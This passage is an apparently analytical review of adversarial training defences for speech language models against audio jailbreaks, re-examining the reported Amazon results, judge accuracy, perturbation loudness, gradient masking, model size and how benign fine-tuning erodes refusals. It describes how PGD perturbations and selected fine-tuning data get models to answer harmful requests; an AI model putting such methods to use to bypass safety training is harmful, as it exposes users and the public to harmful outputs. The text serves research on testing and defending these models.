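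In the Amazon method the penalty is narrower still, because the attack follows the gradient of a different loss. Write aᵢ for the gradient of the loss on the agreeing answer and rᵢ for the gradient of the loss on the refusal. A one-step attack moves sample i by −e × sign(aᵢ), so the loss on the refusal changes by

−e × [ r₁ × sign(a₁) + r₂ × sign(a₂) + … + rₙ × sign(aₙ) ]

If the two gradients have opposite signs at every sample, this equals the full penalty, e times the sum of |rᵢ|. If they have opposite signs at only 80% of samples, and all the |rᵢ| are equal, it equals 60% of the full penalty. Training directly reduces only the sensitivity that the simulated attack exploits.

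All of this holds only for small changes. The gradient changes over 30 or 50 steps of 0.001, so the attack recomputes it at each step. A model's loss can end up nearly flat around the original recording but steep a little further away, so that a short attack fails and a longer one succeeds. The first-order formula can't rule that out, and neither can a training attack that stops after a fixed number of steps.

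A stronger result would be a certificate, which proves that no perturbation below a stated size can change the model's answer to a given recording. Adversarial training doesn't provide one. Alexos and colleagues suggest combining their method with defences that do, and Shamsaie and Modarressi's system gives an idea of how much protection that would add.

To certify an answer, they add random noise to the encoder's output 1,000 times, run the model each time, and sort the replies into nine kinds of intent. The most common kind wins. If its true share of the replies is at least p, where p is more than half, then no shift of the encoder's output smaller than

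R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. Here σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the distance R is measured relative to the shape of the noise. The proof works for any network, however irregular. But even if all 1,000 replies agree, the sample only supports the conclusion that p is at least 0.993, at 99.9% confidence. With their σ of 0.25, R can therefore never exceed 0.616.

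The certificate covered 47.0% of the decisions at a distance of 0.5. The maximum distance corresponds to perturbations about 26 decibels below the level at which a listener could begin to hear them under the speech, though this conversion relies on an unproved estimate. The quietest attacks that the researchers tried were 20 decibels below that level, with four times the energy of the largest perturbations covered, so the certificate covers none of the attacks they tried. Certifying each decision also takes more than 1,000 runs of the model.

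### Later attempts on newer models

A May 2026 survey by Feng and colleagues lists three defences that further train speech language models. The Amazon method is the only one that uses PGD. Another trains on synthetic vectors that imitate malicious inputs, so it does not need harmful recordings. The survey describes training-based defences as costly and hard to scale.

No published study appears to have repeated the Amazon recipe on a current open speech language model. The closest is an experiment by Shamsaie and Modarressi, who used PGD adversarial training as a baseline for their own noise-based method. PGD training reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 76.2% to 15.8%, even though the test attacks ran for 1,000 iterations from five different starting points and the training attacks ran for only ten steps. It also raised the word error rate of the model's speech from 7.4% to 8.9%.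 The noise-based method needed no attacks during training and did better on both measures, with 9.1% jailbreak success and a word error rate of 7.7%. However, Shamsaie and Modarressi give few details of how they set up the baseline, and researchers have little reason to tune a competitor to their own method. Their results are good evidence that adversarial training helps a larger and newer kind of model, but weaker evidence about which method is better.

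Huang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rebellion*, kept the worst-case idea but moved the simulated attack from the sound to the model's internal signals. They trained Qwen2-Audio-7B, an open model, to reason in writing before it answers. During training on harmful questions, they shifted the outputs of its layers in the direction that most increases the loss on the safe response:

shift = ρ × ∇f / ‖∇f‖

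Here f is that loss, ∇f is its gradient, and ρ sets the length of the shift. A single gradient calculation replaces the 30 or 50 steps of the Amazon attack. The shift and the training use the same loss, as in the classical formula. The training set was small, with 1,000 safety examples and 2,000 benign ones.

The team tested the model with AdvWave, a white-box attack that appends a computed sound to the question, and ran the attack separately on each trained model. With a three-second sound, 26.25% of answers were harmful after ordinary reasoning training and 1.25% after the worst-case version. With a twelve-second sound, the figures were 90% and 32.5%. Raising ρ, the strength of the simulated attack, to ten times the chosen value increased harmful answers under the three-second attack to 28.75% and lowered accuracy on a biology test from 46.1% to 38.7%.

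Under the twelve-second attack, 65% of the model's answers began with "Sure", but at least half of those were harmless because the model went on to refuse. The older Flan-T5 models tend to keep complying once they have agreed. With a model that reasons, an agreeing opening doesn't guarantee that the attack has succeeded. The Amazon method's simulated attacks aim only for that opening, so they may train such a model too little against attacks that succeed.

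Some training on altered audio uses clips prepared in advance, so the attacks don't adapt to the model's remaining weaknesses. For example, in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026), researchers added misleading speech to videos and used LoRA to train another open model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, on the results. The attack success rate fell only from 60.6% to 52.0%. The experiment provides little evidence about jailbreaks, because the task was to answer questions about videos correctly.

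## The 2025 results as attacks grew stronger

Alexos and colleagues compared the base model, the safety-tuned copy and the adversarially trained version, all with the 3-billion-parameter backbone. They attacked each version with perturbations computed from its own weights. They used the 66 synthetic test clips, and a language model judged whether each answer was safe.

In the main comparison, the attack ran for 50 iterations. The researchers varied its step size from zero (no attack) to 0.001, the value they had used in training.

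| Step size | Base model, safe answers | Safety tuning, safe answers | Adversarial training, safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 59.1% | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.00005 | 41.5% | 81.2% | 93.9% |
| 0.0001 | 40.9% | 78.8% | 93.9% |
| 0.0002 | 28.8% | 74.2% | 87.9% |
| 0.0005 | 16.7% | 60.6% | 77.3% |
| 0.001 | 12.1% | 48.5% | 71.2% |

The adversarially trained model did best in every row. Under the strongest attack, the base model gave 58 unsafe answers out of 66, the safety-tuned model 34 and the adversarially trained model 19. The base model had no safety tuning but still scored 59.1% on safety without an attack, probably because its benign training data included some refusals. Part of that data came from a public collection that Peri and colleagues had used in 2024 as a source of safety examples.

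Alexos and colleagues write that their method helps particularly against stronger attacks. This is true in percentage points, as its lead over safety tuning grows from about 13 points at the smallest step size to 23 at the largest. But the share of otherwise successful attacks that it prevents falls as attacks grow stronger. The method cut the attack success rate by about 70% at a step size of 0.0001 (from 21.2% to 6.1%), and by 44% at 0.001 (from 51.5% to 28.8%).

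After adversarial training, an attacker needed steps about four times as large to get the same result. The adversarially trained model was 71.2% safe at a step size of 0.001, while the safety-tuned model fell to that level at roughly 0.00025, by interpolation between the table's rows. The same comparison at 77.3% also gives a factor of about four. An attacker can cancel this gain by taking larger steps, but the perturbation is then about 12 decibels louder.

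In a second experiment, the researchers kept the step size at 0.001 and ran the attack for up to 100 iterations. Safety fell for every model as the iterations increased, but the adversarially trained version remained safer than the other two throughout. For most models, safety had levelled off by 100 iterations. The figures in the table come from 50 iterations, so safety may fall below 71.2% even with this attack.

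### The headline gain, restated as attack success

The abstract reports an improvement over safety tuning of "45%-300% relative", depending on the backbone. These percentages are increases in the safety rate, and the corresponding changes in attack success are quite different.

| Backbone | Attack success after safety tuning | Attack success after adversarial training | Increase in safety rate | Reduction in attack success |
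|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 51.5% | 28.8% | 47% | 44% |
| 800 million parameters, best version | 92.4% | 66.7% | 338% | 28% |

The 300% figure is for the smaller model, which still answered two out of three attacked questions unsafely after training. Its safety rate more than quadrupled because it started at 7.6%, or five clips out of 66. The two attack success columns matter more for deciding whether to deploy a model, and the larger model did better on them both before and after training.

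The abstract also attributes the whole range to training with 150 hours of benign speech, but the best small model used 50 hours. With 150 hours, the small model's safety rate was 19.7%, about 160% higher than with safety tuning.

### What a successful attack cost

Alexos and colleagues also counted how many iterations a successful attack needed. For the larger backbone, the average was 8 for the base model, 17 after safety tuning and 19 after adversarial training. They conclude that their method raises the budget an attacker needs. But two more iterations than safety tuning would hardly deter an attacker, since each is only a forward and a backward pass on a two-second clip. For the smaller backbone, the average rose from 13 to 19 in the best case.

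These averages include only the attacks that succeeded, which makes them a poor measure of effort. A version of the larger model trained with less benign data also has an average of 19, yet attacks on it succeeded 81.8% of the time. A fairer count includes the failures. Suppose an attacker works through the test questions at a step size of 0.001 and gives up on each one after 50 iterations:

| Larger backbone | Successes | Failures | Total iterations | Iterations per success |
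|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58 | 8 | about 860 | 15 |
| Safety tuning | 34 | 32 | about 2,180 | 64 |
| Adversarial training | 19 | 47 | about 2,710 | 143 |

By this measure, adversarial training slightly more than doubled the work needed for a jailbreak. But the measure applies to an attacker who doesn't care which question gets answered. An attacker who wants a particular answer either gets it after about 19 iterations or finds that this attack doesn't work on that recording and tries something else.

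### Sixty-six clips and an unreliable judge

Each of the 66 clips is worth 1.5 percentage points. Two entries in the first table, 41.5% and 81.2%, don't match any whole number out of 66, so a clip or two may be missing there. The 71.2% safety rate is 47 clips out of 66, with a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 81%. For the safety-tuned model, 32 out of 66 gives an interval of about 37% to 60%. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the 23-point difference has an interval of roughly 6 to 38 points. Chance in the choice of questions is therefore unlikely to explain the whole advantage, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain. The difference without an attack, 100% against 97%, is two clips, which is too few to be meaningful.

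Those intervals assume that the test set contains 66 separate questions. The team synthesised each harmful question in several voices and describes the test set as samples the models had not seen in training. These samples could be new questions, or new recordings of questions the models had already learned to refuse in another voice. If they are new recordings, the results would make both trained models look safer than they are.

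The selection of results also somewhat favours adversarial training. Alexos and colleagues adversarially trained three versions of each backbone, with different amounts of benign data, and took the headline figures from the version that scored best on the test clips. They report only one safety-tuned version of each backbone.

The judge is a bigger problem for the absolute numbers. Four people labelled 100 answers, 25 each, and the judge caught only 65% of the answers that they considered unsafe. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction for this kind of error. Applied to unsafe answers, it is

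true unsafe share = (u + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

where u is the share of answers that the judge calls unsafe, r is the share of truly unsafe answers that it catches, and s is the share of truly safe answers that it passes. Alexos and colleagues report r but not s. If the judge never raised a false alarm, s would be 1 and the formula would reduce to u divided by r. The attack success rate would then be about 44% after adversarial training, instead of 28.8%, and about 79% after safety tuning, instead of 51.5%. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in ten, the figures would be 34% and 75%.

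Even these corrected figures are rough, because 100 labels are too few to measure the judge's accuracy precisely. If 40 of the labelled answers were unsafe and the judge made no mistakes on the other 60, the method Lee and colleagues recommend puts the true attack success rate after adversarial training between about 27% and 67%. This range allows for error in both the test set and the labels.

The correction also gives an impossible result for the base model, since 87.9% divided by 0.65 is 135%. The judge therefore can't have missed 35% of the unsafe answers in that test. Repeated checking could explain this. In the 2024 study, the team judged the answer after every iteration and stopped at the first harmful one. If the 2025 team did the same, an unsafe answer that the judge missed would often be followed by another at the next iteration. Two independent checks that each catch 65% of unsafe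 answers would together catch 88% of cases, and three would catch 96%. The adversarially trained model's true attack success rate would then be closer to 28.8% than to 44%.

Repeated checking also increases false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers, independently each time, would flag 39% of safe clips at least once in 50 iterations. Without knowing the judge's false-alarm rate, we can't be certain that the judged attack success rate is too low.

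Alexos and colleagues argue that the comparison between models is still fair, since the same judge and prompts scored all of them. But a shared judge makes the comparison fair only if it makes the same kinds of mistakes on every model, and there is evidence against this from text models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels, covering five ways of prompting or attacking four models. The judges' accuracy depended on both the attack and the model, and was often close to chance. On one model, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. The test was deliberately hard, because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so it doesn't show that the Amazon judge's accuracy is also close to chance.

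Leaving false alarms aside, for bias to erase the advantage of adversarial training, the judge would have to catch unsafe answers from the adversarially trained model only 56% as often as those from the safety-tuned one. A gap that large seems unlikely because the two models share a backbone and learned their refusals from the same data. The ranking is probably right, but the percentages could be well off. Feng and colleagues summarise the result in their survey as stronger safety than standard alignment, without giving a number, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

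### How loud were the perturbations?

If samples run from −1 to 1, a single step of 0.001 leaves ordinary speech only about 40 decibels above the perturbation, which seems inconsistent with the figure of more than 50 that Alexos and colleagues give. Measurements by Peri and colleagues in 2024 also suggest a lower figure. Their ratios averaged 62 to 68 decibels with steps of 0.00001, so steps a hundred times larger, in the same number and directions, would give 22 to 28 decibels. Nafez and colleagues treat 27 decibels as the point where a perturbation becomes nearly imperceptible, so the strongest 2025 attack would be close to the limit of what a listener notices. By this estimate, only the smaller step sizes could plausibly stay above 50 decibels. At 0.00005 and 0.0001, adversarial training held attack success to 6.1%, against 19% to 21% for safety tuning, and these results would be the fairest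 summary of how the defence does against very quiet perturbations.

All of this depends on how the software scales the audio, which Alexos and colleagues don't report. Some systems rescale each recording so that its samples have a typical magnitude of 1. A step of 0.001 would then start at 60 decibels, and the claimed 50 decibels would be plausible for many attacks.

A comparison with the 2024 results also hints that the 2025 recordings were on a different scale. In 2024, attacks with steps of 0.00001 broke a safety-tuned speech model with a 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 backbone 95.2% of the time. In 2025, the smallest step was five times larger, but attacks using it succeeded on only 18.8% of clips against a safety-tuned model with the same backbone. The 2025 attack had 50 iterations instead of 100, but most successful attacks in 2024 needed no more than 40. If the 2025 recordings were scaled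 up tenfold, the smallest 2025 step would have been half the size of the 2024 step relative to the audio, which would explain part of the gap.

That can't explain all of the difference, because even after such a correction the strongest 2025 step would be ten times the 2024 one, and the attack still succeeded on only 51.5% of clips. The two models had audio encoders of the same design but different training data, and the judges may have differed too. The attacks may also have had different targets. The 2024 attack aimed for an opening that restated the harmful request, whereas Alexos and colleagues describe sampling general phrases of agreement. A general phrase may be a weaker target, because a model can output one and then give a harmless answer. If so, the 2025 attack was less effective than one that several of the same researchers had already built.

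Very loud perturbations could also affect the results by making the speech hard to understand. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a different defence for audio models, applied PGD to Qwen2-Audio and let each sample move by at most 0.005. The undefended model gave harmful answers to 24.4% of the altered requests, compared with 51.6% of the clean ones. The paper attributes the drop to the speech becoming less intelligible. In the Amazon attacks, fifty steps of 0.001 could in principle move a sample by 0.05, ten times as far. If those perturbations garbled the questions, some of the safe answers would just be misunderstandings. The judge rated 86% of the adversarially trained model's answers as relevant under the strongest attack, compared with 83% after safety tuning. That suggests the model mostly understood what it heard, though a refusal may count as relevant even when the model caught only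 part of the question.

### Does the plateau mean the attack had converged?

The Amazon curves end at 100 iterations. Because they had levelled off by then for most models, Alexos and colleagues conclude that they had tested against a converged attacker, one that would gain nothing from further effort. They cite *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist by researchers who had broken many published defences. It recommends plotting attack success against iterations and looking for a plateau, but also doubling the number of iterations to see whether success increases. It notes that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

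The plateau also appears for only one of the two settings that make the attack stronger. With the other, step size, safety was still falling at the largest value tested. For the adversarially trained model, it fell from 77.3% to 71.2% between the last two rows of the table, and it is not known where the decline would have stopped.

According to the same checklist, an attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation should eventually succeed every time, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) makes the same point. The Amazon attack had no projection, so each additional iteration let it change the recording more. The plateau in its success rate is therefore more likely to mean that the search got stuck than that the defence is strong. The search may have been jumping back and forth because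 its steps were too coarse.

The rule comes from image classification, where an attacker with unlimited freedom can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. It applies less clearly to jailbreaks, because if a model refused every harmful request in every form, no replacement recording would work. But the rule seems to apply to the base model, which answered two in five of the harmful questions unsafely without any attack. Eight of its 66 answers were still judged safe under the strongest attack, which suggests a weakness in the attack or the judge.

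The training itself can cause a search to get stuck, because a model can learn to resist a particular attack by making its gradients useless for finding perturbations that would work. Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences presented at a leading 2018 conference depended on a form of it, and they bypassed six completely and one partially. The checklist therefore advises against testing a model only with the attack used to train it. The larger Amazon model was trained with the same attack that produced the 71.2%, 50 steps of 0.001.

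Several tests could have ruled out masking, but Alexos and colleagues report none of them. One is to start the attack from random points near the original recording, and according to the checklist, at least ten starting points work well. The Amazon attack, as its formula is written, always starts from the unaltered clip. Researchers can also try perturbations prepared on the undefended model, or search for perturbations without using gradients. If either method succeeds on clips where PGD failed, the gradients are misleading.

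Some evidence suggests that the protection is partly real. Safety fell steadily as the steps grew larger, as it should when an attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues tested the original adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues on images and found no sign of masking. Its accuracy under attack held at 47%, while most of the other defences fell to 9% or less. Nasr and colleagues write that training on attacks has been shown to give meaningful robustness only when the attack runs inside the training loop, as it does in the Amazon method. They add that this robustness covers only the kinds of attack used in training.

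The test gave the attacker white-box access, which most people don't have to a commercial speech service because its weights are private. In the 2024 study, perturbations prepared on one model succeeded against the Flan-T5 models at most 6.0% of the time. An outsider using ready-made perturbations against a private, adversarially trained model would probably succeed less than 28.8% of the time. That lower rate wouldn't apply to a model with downloadable weights, or to an attacker who rewords the question instead of using perturbations.

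### Costs and conditions nobody measured

Alexos and colleagues tested only one type of attack, and both their training and test clips were synthetic speech. They explain that no public collection of jailbreak questions read by people was available. Peri and colleagues had recorded 15 people reading 180 harmful questions the year before, so human recordings existed inside Amazon, but the 2025 paper has no results on them. Real speakers hesitate, vary their pace and use cheap microphones in noisy rooms, and nobody has checked whether the protection extends beyond synthetic speech.

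The larger omission is that the researchers report no test of whether the model stayed helpful, although they trained on benign data to keep it so. They write that adversarial training caused no unnecessary loss of performance without an attack, and their evidence is that the trained models refused unaltered harmful questions at least as often as before. A model that refused every question would get a perfect score on that test. It would probably also do well on relevance, since the judging instructions from 2024 count a refusal on safety grounds as a relevant answer.

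The 2024 study by Peri and colleagues shows why safety rates alone are not enough to compare models. They trained one of their Mistral models with and without general instructions in the training data. Without the general instructions, the model answered 91.9% of harmful questions safely but only 54 of 100 harmless questions helpfully. With them, its safety rate fell to 84.2%, but it answered 81 of the harmless questions helpfully.

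A safety rate also can't replace a test of over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 language models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. Over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and the model with the highest rate still complied with 11.70% of the harmful requests.

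One specific reason to check the Amazon recipe for over-refusal is that part of its benign data comes from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that safety tuning mixed with Alpaca consistently caused strong over-refusal in text models. Harmful training questions contain many innocent phrases, and if the benign data rarely includes those phrases, the model learns to treat them as signs of danger. A model trained to refuse "how to rob a bank" might become wary of someone asking how to open a bank account. Benign questions built from the same innocent phrases reduced the problem, even in much smaller amounts. The Amazon team used up to 150 hours of benign speech, but its description doesn't suggest that it chose questions resembling the harmful ones.

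## The 2025 results by model size and training data

Alexos and colleagues' headline figures for the two backbones come from different training mixes. The 3-billion-parameter model did best with 160,000 benign clips, and the 800-million-parameter model did best with 50,000. Alexos and colleagues tried three amounts of benign data on each backbone, always alongside the same 6,600 harmful clips, and attacked every version for 50 iterations at a step size of 0.001. Their percentages correspond to these counts of safe answers out of 66:

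| Training | Benign clips | 800M backbone | 3B backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 3 (4.5%) | 8 (12.1%) |
| Safety tuning | – | 5 (7.6%) | 32 (48.5%) |
| Adversarial training | 25,000 | 17 (25.8%) | 12 (18.2%) |
| Adversarial training | 50,000 | 22 (33.3%) | 40 (60.6%) |
| Adversarial training | 160,000 | 13 (19.7%) | 47 (71.2%) |

The larger model gave 34 more safe answers than the smaller one when both were trained on 160,000 benign clips, but five fewer when they were trained on 25,000. The larger model trained on 25,000 clips also did much worse than plain safety tuning, and hardly better than the base model.

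According to the abstract, 4 hours of harmful speech is enough for a significant gain. With those 4 hours, the larger backbone gave between 12 and 47 safe answers, depending on the benign data. On these figures, a developer with only 25,000 benign clips and a 3-billion-parameter model would have had better results without adversarial training.

### Which gaps could be chance

With so few test questions, the usual formula for a confidence interval is unreliable. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated small tests and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. They recommend Wilson intervals, which behave better in small samples, or Bayesian ones. A method built on Wilson intervals gives these ranges for the main comparisons, treating the versions as independent samples:

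| Comparison | Safe answers | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B: 50,000 clips against 25,000 | 40 and 12 | 42 | 26 to 56 |
| 3B: 160,000 clips against 50,000 | 47 and 40 | 11 | −5 to 26 |
| 3B: safety tuning against 25,000 clips | 32 and 12 | 30 | 14 to 44 |
| 3B: 50,000 clips against safety tuning | 40 and 32 | 12 | −5 to 28 |
| 800M: 50,000 clips against 160,000 | 22 and 13 | 14 | −1 to 28 |
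| 25,000 clips: 800M against 3B | 17 and 12 | 8 | −7 to 21 |
| 160,000 clips: 3B against 800M | 47 and 13 | 52 | 35 to 64 |

The larger model's collapse at 25,000 clips and the gap between the two model sizes at 160,000 are both far too large to be explained by the choice of questions. The smaller model's peak at 50,000 is much less certain because it rests on a difference of nine clips. Alexos and colleagues advise developers to consider model size when choosing the data mix, but that peak is half of the evidence for their advice.

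Comparing the versions clip by clip would be a more sensitive test than comparing totals, because every version answered the same 66 clips. The smaller model was safe on 22 of them when trained on 50,000 clips and on 13 when trained on 160,000. If the 22 included all 13, the two versions would disagree on nine clips, all in favour of the 50,000-clip version, and chance would produce a split that uneven about once in 256 times. If the two versions had no safe clips in common, the disagreements would split 22 to 13, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. The paper gives only totals, so either case is possible.

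These calculations don't account for random variation between training runs, and each row of the first table comes from a single reported run. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned text models on harmless instructions five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, a model with a billion parameters complied with between 73% and 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. A nine-point variation would obscure most of the differences among the small Amazon models, but it is far smaller than the 42-point difference between two versions of the large one. Adversarial training may be less stable than ordinary fine-tuning, though.

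### Capacity, starting safety and the training attack

The larger model was already more robust than the smaller one before adversarial training, which did not widen the gap. The safety-tuned models never saw an adversarial input in training, yet the larger one answered 27 more clips safely. Between the best adversarially trained versions, the difference was 25, as adversarial training added 17 safe answers to the smaller model and 15 to the larger one. Alexos and colleagues suggest that the larger model is more robust because it has more capacity to learn from adversarial inputs. This is plausible, since Mądry and colleagues found something similar in image networks, but it does not explain the gap between the safety-tuned models.

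The larger model did better under attack partly because it was safer to begin with. Before any attack, the larger base model answered 59.1% of the harmful questions safely and the smaller one 48.4%. Safety tuning raised these figures to 97.0% and 85.3%, and adversarial training to 100% and 90.7%. (The smaller model's percentages don't match any whole number out of 66, so the team may have scored a different number of clips.) The larger model's lead of about 12 points after safety tuning is too small to explain the whole 41-point gap under attack.

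The training attacks also differed in length, with 30 iterations for the smaller model and 50 for the larger one. The team tested both with 50, so the smaller model's test attack was longer than any it was trained on. This may have reduced its share of safe answers after adversarial training, but it doesn't affect the results for the safety-tuned pair.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the two safety-tuned models. The 2025 safety rate counts every unsafe answer against the model, whereas the 2024 study left out irrelevant ones. Under attack, 92.4% of the smaller model's answers were unsafe but only 69% were relevant, so at least 23% were both unsafe and irrelevant. By the 2024 rule, the attack success rate would be between 61% and 69% for the smaller model and between 34% and 52% for the larger one. The gap would shrink from 41 points to between 10 and 35.

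The two backbones also come from separate pretraining runs, which can affect how often jailbreaks succeed even between models of the same size. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 text models of the same size the same safety training. They attributed 49% of the variance in jailbreak success to the pretraining data, 32% to the particular pretraining run and 19% to the seed used in later training, all with wide margins of error. If two runs of the same recipe can differ noticeably, comparing one small model with one large model can't show the effect of size.

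### What the benign data changed

Alexos and colleagues suggest that the smaller model may have declined at 160,000 clips because of overfitting, which means learning the training examples too closely and doing worse on new ones. More data usually reduces overfitting, and they report no results on the training clips, which would have shown whether it happened. The term fits the larger model at 25,000 clips better, because a model with a lot of capacity, trained repeatedly on a small dataset, could learn to refuse the particular harmful clips in it without learning to resist new attacks.

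The effect of the amount of benign data is also hard to isolate. The team ran the same number of epochs each time, so a bigger dataset meant longer training as well as more variety.

| Benign clips | Benign clips per attacked clip | Benign clips processed over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 3.8 | about 1.25 million |
| 50,000 | 7.6 | about 2.5 million |
| 160,000 | 24 | about 8 million |

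The benign collection seems to include refusals, so training on more of it probably meant training on more refusals. After the team fine-tuned text-only versions of the backbones "for safety" on the collection's written portion, the models answered 91.2% and 97.8% of the harmful questions safely. A random subset of 25,000 clips would contain about a sixth as many refusals as the full collection. Some of the larger model's improvement may come from the extra training on refusals, which would help explain why supposedly benign data made it safer.

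Results on text models also suggest that a higher proportion of safety data isn't always better. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into fine-tuning on mathematics problems. With one safety dataset, a small number of examples sharply reduced the attack success rate, but adding more sometimes raised it again. The paper tentatively attributes this to the model overfitting to the few kinds of risk in those examples. In the Amazon experiment, attacked clips made up about 21% of the mix with 25,000 benign clips and 4% with 160,000. The larger model's collapse at the highest proportion is consistent with that explanation, though the smaller model did not collapse there.

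### Size in other speech models

In the 2024 study, the larger models were easier to break. Peri and colleagues found that 80% of the successful attacks on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral models needed fewer than 20 iterations, while attacks on the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 models needed up to 40. The final success rates were similar.

Size is again only one of several differences between the models. Flan-T5 has an encoder that reads the whole input and a separate decoder that writes the answer, whereas Mistral has only a decoder. After safety fine-tuning on the same written material, text-only Flan-T5 answered 97.8% of harmful questions safely, compared with 63.9% for text-only Mistral. The Mistral speech models therefore began with weaker refusals, which an attack can presumably overcome in fewer steps. They were also far more helpful on harmless questions, and a model that rarely gives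 useful answers may be harder to push into giving harmful ones.

Two newer families, Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma-3n, allow model sizes to be compared within the same design. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) used white-box attacks to alter a harmless spoken phrase so that undefended models responded to it with harmful content. Three automated judges scored the answers for two sets of harmful requests, giving six comparisons for each family. Qwen2.5-Omni with 7 billion parameters was more robust than the 3-billion version in three of the six, and Gemma-3n with 4 billion was more robust than the 2-billion version in four. On the smaller set of requests, the judges disagreed about which Qwen model was safer. One put attack success at 87.0% for the smaller model and 78.3% for the larger, while another put it at 91.3% and 100%.

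A clearer trend appears in speech recognition, where the attacker only has to cause errors. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, attacked every size of the original Whisper recogniser. The table shows results for the multilingual versions. The white noise was as loud as the speech, and the PGD perturbation had about 1/3,000 of the speech's energy.

| Parameters | Word error rate, clean | With white noise | Under PGD at 35 dB | Attacker's chosen sentence transcribed | Signal-to-perturbation ratio of that attack |
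|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 million | 5.8% | 93.2% | 103% | 82.3% | 36.6 dB |
| 74 million | 3.4% | 77.9% | 90.3% | 76.5% | 35.1 dB |
| 244 million | 2.0% | 52.0% | 75.4% | 52.9% | 32.0 dB |
| 769 million | 1.5% | 36.5% | 49.5% | 64.7% | 29.5 dB |
| 1.55 billion | 1.6% | 32.6% | 45.3% | 82.4% | 26.6 dB |

Increasing the number of parameters fortyfold cut errors under PGD attacks by more than half, but the largest model still got nearly one word in two wrong. Size helped about as much against white noise, so the larger models may simply be better at recognising degraded speech.

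A much larger training set did not help against PGD. Olivier and Raj ran the same attack on a recogniser with 165 million parameters, trained only on the 960 hours of Librispeech. Its word error rate was 75.9%, almost the same as that of the 244-million-parameter Whisper model, which was trained on about 700 times as much speech.

Jailbreaks more closely resemble the harder attack in the last two columns, in which the attacker wants a particular output. This attack's success rate fell and then rose again with model size, but with only 17 recordings the pattern means little. The perturbations grew steadily louder, by 10 decibels (ten times the energy) from the smallest model to the largest, so larger models made the attack easier to hear but did not prevent it.

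Size did not protect Whisper from a stronger attack in 2026 either. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered recordings using only the 244-million-parameter version. On those recordings, the large version had a word error rate of 53%, and an adversarially trained copy of the smallest version had a rate of 65%.

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven text models and found lower attack success in larger ones, but the trend was not statistically significant. Two Flan-T5 models are too few to test for such a trend.

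### How benign training can erode refusals

Further training on harmless questions can make a speech language model less safe, even without an attacker. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned three open models on ordinary spoken questions about history, geography and science, recorded by native speakers with 11 English accents. They kept each audio encoder frozen and used LoRA to adapt the backbone. They then played the models 520 harmful requests in unaltered synthetic speech and measured how often the models complied.

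The researchers also varied which questions went into training. They converted the benign and harmful recordings into vectors, ranked the benign ones by their distance from the nearest harmful one, and trained the model on either the closest or the farthest quarter. Some tests used vectors from the model's own encoder, and others used vectors from a program that compares the meaning of transcripts.

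| Harmful requests answered | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4.6% | 7.7% | 0.2% |
| Random quarter of the data | 5.4% | 13.9% | 5.2% |
| Closest quarter, model's own encoder | 58.1% | 14.8% | 30.1% |
| Closest quarter, by meaning | 87.1% | 20.2% | 9.4% |
| Farthest quarter, by meaning | 3.3% | 3.3% | 5.2% |

The effect of a given selection depended heavily on the model. It also varied with the amount of data, but not in a consistent direction. With random selections of 25%, 50% and 75% of the data, Kimi-Audio's compliance was 5.4%, 2.9% and 32.7%. With the questions closest in meaning, it fell from 87.1% to 27.5% and then 16.9% as the selection grew, perhaps because the larger selections included more distant questions.

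A developer couldn't find the risky questions by reading them. When distance was measured with a Whisper encoder, one of the benign questions closest to a harmful request was about when the polio vaccine was developed, and the harmful request nearest to it was about hacking a corporate network. Selecting questions by meaning produced pairs on related subjects, but the benign questions were still innocent.

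Fine-tuning left the models' general abilities mostly intact, with accuracy on a reasoning benchmark changing by between −5.3 and +0.7 percentage points. Roh and colleagues traced the problem to the later layers of the backbone in two of the models, where a signal associated with refusing almost disappeared. They also tested one fine-tuned version of each model with an explicit instruction to refuse harmful requests, placed before the conversation. Compliance with those requests fell from between 24% and 66% to between 0% and 0.6%. They did not test the instruction against computed perturbations.

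The individual percentages may not be very stable. Training Kimi-Audio on one set of questions raised its compliance to 87.1%, but compliance was 1.0% when the researchers added café noise to the same questions and 18.5% when they added traffic noise. The researchers also used a single speech synthesiser for all the harmful requests, so some of the measured closeness may reflect the sound of synthetic voices.

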